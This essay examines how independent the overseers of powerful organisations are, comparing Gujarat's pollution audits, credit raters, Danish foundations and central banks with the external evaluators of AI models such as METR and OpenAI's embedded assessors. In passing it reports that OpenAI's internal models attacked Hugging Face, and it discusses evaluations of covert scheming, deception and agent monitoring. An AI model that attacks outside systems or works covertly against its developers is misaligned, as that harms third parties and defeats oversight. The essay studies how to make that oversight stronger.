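Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards are strict on paper. A firm cannot audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files false reports.

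*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

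- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They had staff from engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

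Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The regulator took little interest in the reports because it thought they were unreliable. The new arrangement cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement also appeared when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the reform worked at least partly by giving the same firms better reasons to report truthfully, not only by attracting more honest auditors.

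The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely, made most of the reductions.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, nobody can tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor on higher pay could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. Repeating the measurements would achieve little if factories chose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would still win customers.

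### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but now the borrowers usually do. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds.

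When only Moody's charged bond issuers, its ratings were higher on average than those from Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was in bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had lower credit quality, where both the issuer and the agency had more to gain from a generous rating.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because Standard & Poor's chose when to switch. A higher rating is also not necessarily wrong. But Duflo and colleagues cite a later study by Strobl and Xia with a similar result. It compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

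### METR's money and its access

METR is an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help and how dangerous that could be. It seeks donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But companies give it free use of their models, which it needs for evaluations and also uses for its own research and engineering.

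Evaluators depend on developers more for access than for money. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR could pay to use a released American model like any other customer, but it would not see the model's full reasoning or the versions the company keeps for itself.

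METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could survive a dispute with one of them. But if Anthropic denied it access, METR couldn't learn about Anthropic's models by studying Google's.

Companies have also controlled what METR can publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, as METR (2026) disclosed in a note at the top. The terms were similar in October, when METR staff reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

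Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

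Part of the evidence for these judgements is secret. Examples in Anthropic's internal report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but Anthropic left those examples out of the public version, so readers cannot judge them. The reviewers also relied entirely on Anthropic's own document for this review.

A reviewer may soften a draft because the company could veto it, even if it never does. This review was critical enough to suggest that the effect was small. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

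By November the terms had improved. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. Readers could then judge how much they were taking on trust, although they still could not check the missing evidence.

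### OpenAI's embedded assessors

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them continuing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four "embedded assessors". It had also recently let METR test the systems it uses to monitor its own AI agents.

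The table draws on three accounts of the terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement at length. The other two are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
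| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks, starting in early December |

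OpenAI chose all four organisations. It must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because a spy or a competitor's employee could do real damage. But OpenAI had also decided what it wanted outsiders to look at. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for their work in September. One of the principles gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

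Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and desks. Transluce still has something to lose, because the two plan a broader assessment in early 2027. An assessor that hopes to return with more access has some reason to please the developer the first time, much as an auditor in Gujarat had reason to please a factory that might hire it again.

Goodfire is harder to call independent. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in its favour, but Mowshowitz still thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. These rules would do less to address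 a possible purchase of the whole firm.

The access also falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. This would probably make an engineer hesitate to raise a complaint about a manager.

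OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce does not claim to have employee-like access and will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives or directly to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also get Transluce's full findings. OpenAI can ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be removed from the public version, and Transluce can say if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms are similar, and they state that OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally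 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one of them. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also internal. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in another internal model, it would tell the committee but could not tell the public.

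GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit can show how a company behaves while assessors are present. A continuous assessment would also cover the weeks before a rushed launch, when a company has most reason to cut corners.

### Could AI copy Gujarat's reforms?

The AI evaluators refuse payment, which addresses the same problem that the central pool solved in Gujarat. A shared fund would still help, because donations limit how many evaluators there can be. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised $17 million. If a body outside the industry handed out the money, evaluators could grow without relying on any one donor or developer.

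Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluators than for Gujarat's auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all certified to do the same routine work, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine an advanced model from the inside. With four qualified evaluators and five developers, each developer would soon have dealt with every evaluator, though it still could not reject one for being too strict.

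Repeat checks would be fairly easy to arrange if developers had to keep the models and records that the first evaluator used. A second team could then redo a fifth of the tests. The accuracy bonus would transfer only in part, because it requires a second measurement to compare with the first. A college technician can measure the same chimney ten days later, and two teams can count how often a model deceives its user on the same thousand tasks. But nobody can use a second measurement to check an estimate of the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe.

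### Friends, former colleagues and shared beliefs

A levy would not remove the dependence that comes from social ties, which METR has disclosed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to stand aside, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

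People also move between developers, evaluators and oversight bodies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review of Anthropic's risk report, used to work at OpenAI. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano set up after leaving OpenAI. Christiano was later one of Anthropic's first trustees, and he now sits on the OpenAI committee that will receive Transluce's full findings. None of this is improper, and few other people know enough to do these jobs. But evaluators and overseers who come from the same small circle may all make the same mistake.

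Many people in that circle believe advanced AI could be catastrophic, and some also believe a careful company should build it before a careless one does. An evaluator who holds both beliefs might hesitate to publish a finding that would slow the company they consider most careful. An evaluator who holds only the first might exaggerate a danger. Either could make these mistakes without being offered a bribe or a job, and would think they were serving the public.

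Assigning evaluators at random would not fix this, because there are so few of them that the person chosen would often be a friend of someone involved. Having outsiders repeat the checks would help more. These could be academics from other fields or staff from the government testing institutes in Britain and the United States. They would take longer to understand the models, and the American institute has its own conflicts of interest.

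Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The charge that METR lacks independence looks too strong, since METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and an evaluator protecting its friends would be unlikely to do that. Gyges's other objections, that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, are harder to answer.

### Licensed private certifiers

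Two proposals would give private evaluators more authority by writing them into law. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want governments to require developers and users of AI to buy oversight from a private regulator that the government has licensed. The government would decide what the oversight has to achieve, for instance a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving it, and the government would audit them against that goal. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, though he and Gillian Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before the company existed.)

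They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies with the skill have no right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Under regulatory markets, elected politicians would decide how much risk is acceptable. The translator in Lisbon would then have a say in that decision through elections, provided that Portugal or the European Union set its own limit.

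In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government-authorised private body could certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could no longer sue the developer for that harm.

The effect on safety would depend heavily on how strict the certifier was. In the earlier example, releasing a risky model would earn its developer $1 billion and do $10 billion of expected harm to others. Suppose the harm would come from customers' misuse, and ordinary law made the developer pay for 12% of it, or $1.2 billion. The developer would then hold the model back. If certification reduced its share to 4%, or $0.4 billion, the developer would gain $0.6 billion by releasing the model, and would do so unless the certifier stopped it.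 Ball does not think lawsuits are an adequate way to govern advanced AI in any case. The protection would not cover an accident like the Hugging Face attack, in which no customer misused anything.

Under both proposals, developers would choose among competing certifiers, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. The usual worry is that certifiers will compete by being lenient. This is less of a risk when evaluation is voluntary, because a developer that wants to reassure sceptics gains little from an evaluator known to be lenient. But once the law requires a certificate, or rewards developers for having one, a certificate is worth buying even if it convinces nobody. Factories in Gujarat paid for audits that the regulator did not believe, because they could legally be closed for failing to submit one.

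Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard is that the government would license and audit the private regulators. Suppose a private regulator earns $2 million a year from each of five developers, and one of them threatens to leave unless it approves a doubtful model. If the regulator refuses, it loses $2 million. If it gives in and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $10 million. To maximize its expected income that year, it should refuse if the chance of discovery is above 20%. But if that developer provides half of the $10 million, the threshold rises to 50%. Advanced AI has few developers and some of them are enormous, so a regulator could easily depend on one of them for that much of its income.

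The government would also have to be able to recognise lenient certification. That is feasible for fraud or car accidents, where a bad certifier's record would soon look worse than its competitors'. It is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a disaster each year is 1% under strict certification and 2% under lenient certification. The chance of going ten years without a disaster is then about 90% under the strict certifier and 82% under the lenient one. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would probably find no disasters under either.

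Ball's proposal also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but because certification is voluntary, developers could go back to the ordinary law if certifiers became very strict. Certifiers could therefore demand only as much caution as the protection from lawsuits was worth to a developer.

Governments could adopt Gujarat's remedy by licensing several certifiers and assigning them to developers at random. Developers could then no longer threaten to switch certifiers, but this would weaken the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark count on to produce better methods of oversight. Certifiers could still compete on accuracy if the government gave more work to those whose results held up when another team repeated the tests. Boeing chose and paid the people who checked the 737 MAX, and that case suggests that some change of this kind would be worth the reduced competition.

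California's SB 53 does not require the outside audits that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that no one was forcing the company to do them.

### Reporting without the power to stop

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the auditors reported to a regulator that could act on their findings. The regulator's files on the factories in the study record 4,269 actions after inspections between 2008 and 2011, ranging from warning letters to orders to cut off a factory's electricity, which the auditors had no power to issue themselves.

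Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR does not work for anyone with power over Anthropic. Transluce is in a somewhat stronger position at OpenAI because it can report its findings to a committee that can halt a release.

An evaluator can still refuse to continue, which would embarrass the company, or publish and hope that somebody else acts. In its review of Anthropic, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing, and could not have made Anthropic slow down at any point in between. According to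 NPR, METR's findings on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work prompted calls for new regulation.

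## Long-serving trustees outside AI: Danish foundations and central banks

Unlike METR, Danish foundations and central banks hold real power, and investors or voters who dislike their decisions can't easily dismiss the people who run them. Defenders argue that this security lets those people plan further ahead. Both kinds of institution have records going back decades, while Anthropic's trust is three years old.

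### How a foundation controls a company

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns and controls an ordinary business. The founder gives it a controlling block of shares and a charter, and cannot take the shares back. These foundations are common in Denmark, and the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) also lists Germany's Robert Bosch and India's Tata Group as examples.

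The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns only about 28% of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk, but it controls the company because most of its shares carry ten times the votes of those traded on the stock exchange. The foundation uses its votes to choose the company's directors, who hire the managers, and spends its dividends mainly on research. Most foundation boards choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg, is an exception, since the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects its board from among the academy's members.

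Economists would normally expect foundation ownership to go badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets richer when the company does well. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, find it striking that self-appointing boards have long had complete control of so many successful companies.

The Danish Business Authority supervises these foundations. A board needs the Authority's consent to change the charter, and the Authority can remove board members who neglect their duties. It checks whether a board has followed the law and the charter, not whether its decisions are wise. So a Danish foundation has a public enforcer, which Anthropic's trust lacks, but the enforcer protects the founder's wishes, which need not include the public's welfare. For example, the Augustinus Foundation, a large donor to Danish culture, is also the main shareholder in a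 cigar maker.

Insulated boards can still act quickly. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's shares lost well over half their value in about 16 months, the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out the company's chair and six other directors. The foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company's board the following month. Ordinary shareholders could not have stopped this. It is hard to say whether the foundation was acting on the company's long-term interests or reacting to the share price like any other owner.

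### Patient owners or patient founders?

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies by type of owner. Foundations kept their companies far longer than other owners did. Foundation-owned companies also replaced managers less often, borrowed less and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour.

Each of these results can also be read less favorably. A board that rarely replaces managers may be patient or too comfortable with them. Low borrowing helps a company survive a bad year but can also mean it passes up good investments. A foundation whose charter forbids a sale will hold its shares for a long time whether or not its board thinks about the future.

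Profits are a useful check, since lazy boards should produce low profits. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found that among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, those owned by foundations did slightly better than the others. Later studies mostly found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as investor-owned ones. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a comparison across 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings while staying financially competitive. These ratings are weaker evidence than profits because they depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves.

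This doesn't show that foundations cause the difference. Founders do not set up foundations to own failing companies, and founders who give away a fortune may already have been unusually patient. Suppose that patient founders' companies have a 60% chance of lasting 50 years, whoever owns them, and other companies have a 20% chance. If all patient founders and no others set up foundations, foundation-owned companies will be three times as likely to last that long, even though foundation ownership has no effect. Researchers can match companies by size and industry, but not by the founder's patience, which company accounts don't record.

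Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* partly avoids this problem by comparing 113 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another, since all of them had founders who chose the form. Companies did better when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's management, for example because fewer people served in both places. The cause might run the other way, since a board can more easily keep its distance from a company that is doing well. But if distance does help, the large overlap between the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's is a bad sign. Novo Nordisk has also just moved toward more overlap.

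Most of this research comes from Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and a few co-authors, and foundations paid for part of it. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the project behind their 2018 study. The Carlsberg Foundation gave Thomsen about a million kroner for further work in 2020. This funding is no reason to dismiss the findings. Thomsen also acknowledges the limits of foundation ownership, warning in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018) that it needs a climate of good governance "that cannot be taken for granted".

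Boards with no owners above them can probably run large companies for generations without ruining them, which is more than standard theory predicts. But the studies measure how well the foundations looked after their companies, and provide much less evidence about how the foundations treated everyone else.

### The chocolate company that Pennsylvania would not let go

A similar American trust shows what can happen when a public enforcer does step in. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left control of his company to a trust that supports a boarding school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust held about 77% of the company's votes and had more than half of its money in Hershey shares, so a collapse in chocolate sales would have sharply reduced the school's income.

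In July 2002 the trustees announced that they might sell the company and spread their investments. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered about $12.5 billion. Residents feared for the town's factories. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, who was then running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and in early September a judge temporarily blocked it. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale.

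Fisher's legal role was to protect the charity's beneficiaries, who were the school's present and future pupils. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that his intervention cost the trust roughly $850 million. They found that Hershey's shares rose by more than 25%, adjusted for market movements, when the trustees announced the plan, and fell by nearly 12% when they dropped it. The shares have risen several-fold since then, but so has the American stock market, where a diversified trust would have put much of its money.

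Fisher had a case, because Milton Hershey had built the town as well as the school, and a factory worker who loses a job to a takeover is also affected by the trustees' decision. The legislature agreed with him and soon required trustees to consider the local community before such a sale. But unlike the workers, children who would need the school in 2040 could not vote in November 2002. An elected enforcer will tend to hear from the beneficiaries who live nearby now. California's attorney general faced similar incentives when he counted OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among his achievements.

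### Why a government might tie its own hands

Central banks are the best-known attempt to keep decisions away from elections. The usual argument for this begins with Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by binding itself in advance. In one example, a government does not want anyone to live on a flood plain, so it says it will never build dams there. People build houses there anyway, because they can foresee that once the houses exist, the dams will be worth their cost and the government will build them.

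This is called time inconsistency. A promise is time-inconsistent if it is best to make it today but no longer best to keep it when the time comes.

Inflation works in much the same way. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. In an invented country, unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by one point for every point of surprise inflation. The government would like no inflation and 3% unemployment. It measures its dissatisfaction as

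L = π² + (u − 3)²

where π is inflation and u is unemployment, both in per cent.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises no inflation and keeps its word | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0% | 1% | 4% | 2 |
| People no longer believe the promise | 2% | 2% | 5% | 8 |
| A stricter central banker decides | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 4.25 |

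If people believe the promise, the government gains by breaking it. But people understand the temptation, so they expect inflation and build it into wages. They expect 2%, because at that rate the government would no longer find a further surprise worth the extra inflation. The government could deliver zero inflation, but unemployment would then rise to 7% and L would be 16. So the country gets inflation and no extra jobs, although everyone would have preferred the outcome in the first row.

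In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The last row assumes a central banker who gives inflation four times as much weight as the public does. Expected inflation drops to 0.5%, and the public is nearly as well off as if the government could keep its word.

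The stricter central banker does less to reduce unemployment in a recession. Suppose an unexpected recession adds two points to unemployment after people have agreed their wages. The government would have used inflation to offset one of those points, leaving unemployment at 6%. The stricter central banker offsets only 0.4 of a point, leaving it at 6.6%. Rogoff concluded that the ideal central banker is stricter on inflation than the public, but not so strict as to ignore unemployment.

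In Mansbridge's selection model, the principal chooses an agent who wants the same things, whereas Rogoff's central banker is useful because their aims differ a little from the principal's. Following Rogoff, someone choosing a trustee for future generations might pick a person who fears disasters more than most voters do. That person would also sometimes block an AI model that would have done a great deal of good.

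### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the most famous evidence for the argument in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They ranked the central banks of 16 rich countries by legal independence and compared inflation between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

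Sixteen countries is a small sample, and Germans may have had both an independent central bank and low inflation because they hated inflation after the hyperinflation of 1923. Adam Posen (1993) sharpened this objection in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation*, arguing that central banks can fight inflation only while a powerful group, usually the financial industry, protects them from angry politicians. In his view, countries with strong banks and investors get both low inflation and an independent central bank, while a law declaring the central bank independent changes little where banks and investors are weak.

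Later research suggests that independence has some effect. In *More Effective than We Thought* (2020), Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez found lower inflation where central banks had more legal independence, using data from 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013. But governments chose when to grant that independence, often as part of a wider reform, so other parts of the reform may explain some of the difference.

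Thomas Drechsel's *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) is less exposed to the German objection because it studies a single country. Drechsel collected records of personal contacts between American presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and used Richard Nixon's push for cheaper credit before the 1972 election to identify the effects of pressure. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by roughly 7% over the following decade without raising output. Americans' general dislike of inflation cannot easily explain this result, because that dislike did not change each time Nixon pressed the Fed. However, the estimate depends heavily on one president and one chairman.

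Nixon got the policy he wanted without changing the law. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder found reports of political pressure on about a tenth of central banks in an average year between 2010 and 2018, nearly always for looser policy. Strong legal protection did not reliably prevent it. The evidence therefore favours independence in practice, which depends only partly on statute.

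### Two Supreme Court rulings

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* how far Congress can protect the heads of federal agencies from removal by the president. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner in March 2025 because keeping them did not suit his administration's priorities.

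The Court ruled for Trump by 6 to 3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected such commissioners since 1935. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. He also argued that independence weakens democracy by making it harder for voters to know whom to blame: "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". This is a good argument, but it applies only to people who can vote.

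The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) went the other way by 5 to 4. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, with one ending every two years, so a president who waits for terms to expire fills two seats in four years. The law lets the president remove a governor earlier only "for cause". Roberts held that this requires a substantial reason, and that Cook had to receive the evidence against her and a chance to answer it. He worried that governments often favour "ephemeral short-term gains over long-term growth".

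That concern would apply to many agencies. Roberts based the exception on history, because the first two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, were also largely free of presidential control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*. Justice Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

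The protection is also weaker than it sounds. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that presidents can still fire governors if they establish cause more carefully. The White House has since set up a committee to consider removing Cook. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that its members are Trump's top economic adviser and two other Trump appointees. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made and said she would not attend. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) says the hearing is on 14 December. If Trump fires her again, a court will have to decide whether the allegation is serious enough to justify removing her.

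### What an AI agency could still be

If Congress created a commission that could refuse to license a dangerous model, the president could almost certainly dismiss its commissioners at will, because the Supreme Court treats writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them as executive work. A president who wanted an American model released before a Chinese one could replace the commissioners the same week. Congress could not easily avoid this by giving the licensing power to the Federal Reserve, because Roberts warned in a footnote that *Cook* does not cover new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

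Offices that only investigate and inform may fall outside the rule, so Congress might be able to protect the head of an institute that tested models and reported what it found. But like METR, that institute could not order anyone to stop.

Congress could also make it harder for a commission to act without support from both parties. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members or more than a simple majority. If four of five commissioners had to agree and no party could hold more than three seats, the president could still fire the two members from the other party, but the remaining three could not decide anything. Whether that protected the public would depend on the rules for releasing models. New models would stay off the market if developers needed a licence before release, but developers could release any model if the rules allowed it unless the commission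 objected.

*Slaughter* concerns the federal constitution's rules for the president, so it does not stop California from protecting its own regulators against its governor. But a federal law that overrode state AI rules would leave those regulators with little to do.

### Knowing when a trustee has failed

When New Zealand made its central bank independent in 1989, it gave the bank a published inflation target and let the government dismiss the governor for missing it. Politicians no longer controlled each decision but could still tell whether the bank was doing its job. Interest rates usually affect inflation within about two years, so they did not have to wait long to find out. Anyone could see that the Federal Reserve had missed its 2% target when American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022.

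A trustee for people born in 2090 has no such numerical target to meet. If it lets a developer release a model that slowly makes a catastrophe more likely, or blocks one that would have cured diseases for centuries, its record may still look respectable in 2030. Danish foundations are easier to judge because their companies publish accounts, but a company can earn good profits for a century at other people's expense. Legislators could set an AI trustee shorter-term targets, such as publishing a report of every serious incident within 30 days. These would expose a lazy or secretive trustee, but not one that reported everything on time and misjudged the danger.

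Central bank independence also benefits people who are alive today. Savers and bond investors lose money when inflation rises, and on Posen's account the financial industry is largely responsible for keeping politicians from interfering. The voters whom time inconsistency hurts may also come to see that they are better off with a strict central bank. By contrast, the people who would gain most from a strict AI trustee cannot lobby for it, and the investors who can would often gain more from a lenient one.

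## Public guardians for future generations: Israel, Hungary and Wales

People not yet born cannot lobby for a strict trustee, so Israel, Hungary and Wales have each paid an official to represent them. Israel's office lasted five years, and Hungary's lasted less than four before parliament reduced it to a deputy's post. The Welsh office is ten years old and still operating.

The table draws mainly on two comparative studies, *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024) and *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026).

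| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Amendment to the law on parliament, 2001 | Amendment to the law on ombudsmen, 2007 | Well-being of Future Generations Act, 2015 |
| Who appoints | The speaker of parliament, from a shortlist | Parliament, by a two-thirds vote | The Welsh Government |
| Term | Five years, renewable | Six years | Seven years |
| Staff | 4 | 34 | 28 |
| Budget | A separate line in parliament's budget | Apparently sufficient | £1.8 million at its peak |
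| Strongest power | Time to study a bill before parliament debates it | Holding up official decisions and going to court | Making public bodies explain why they reject its advice |
| What became of it | Vacant from 2006, later abolished | A deputy's post since 2012 | Still active |

### Israel's power to delay

Yosef Lapid, who led a small liberal party, proposed the Israeli office in 2000. The law, translated in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), covered 12 areas, from natural resources to technology. Three members of parliament and three academics drew up the shortlist for commissioner, and nobody active in politics in the previous two years could apply.

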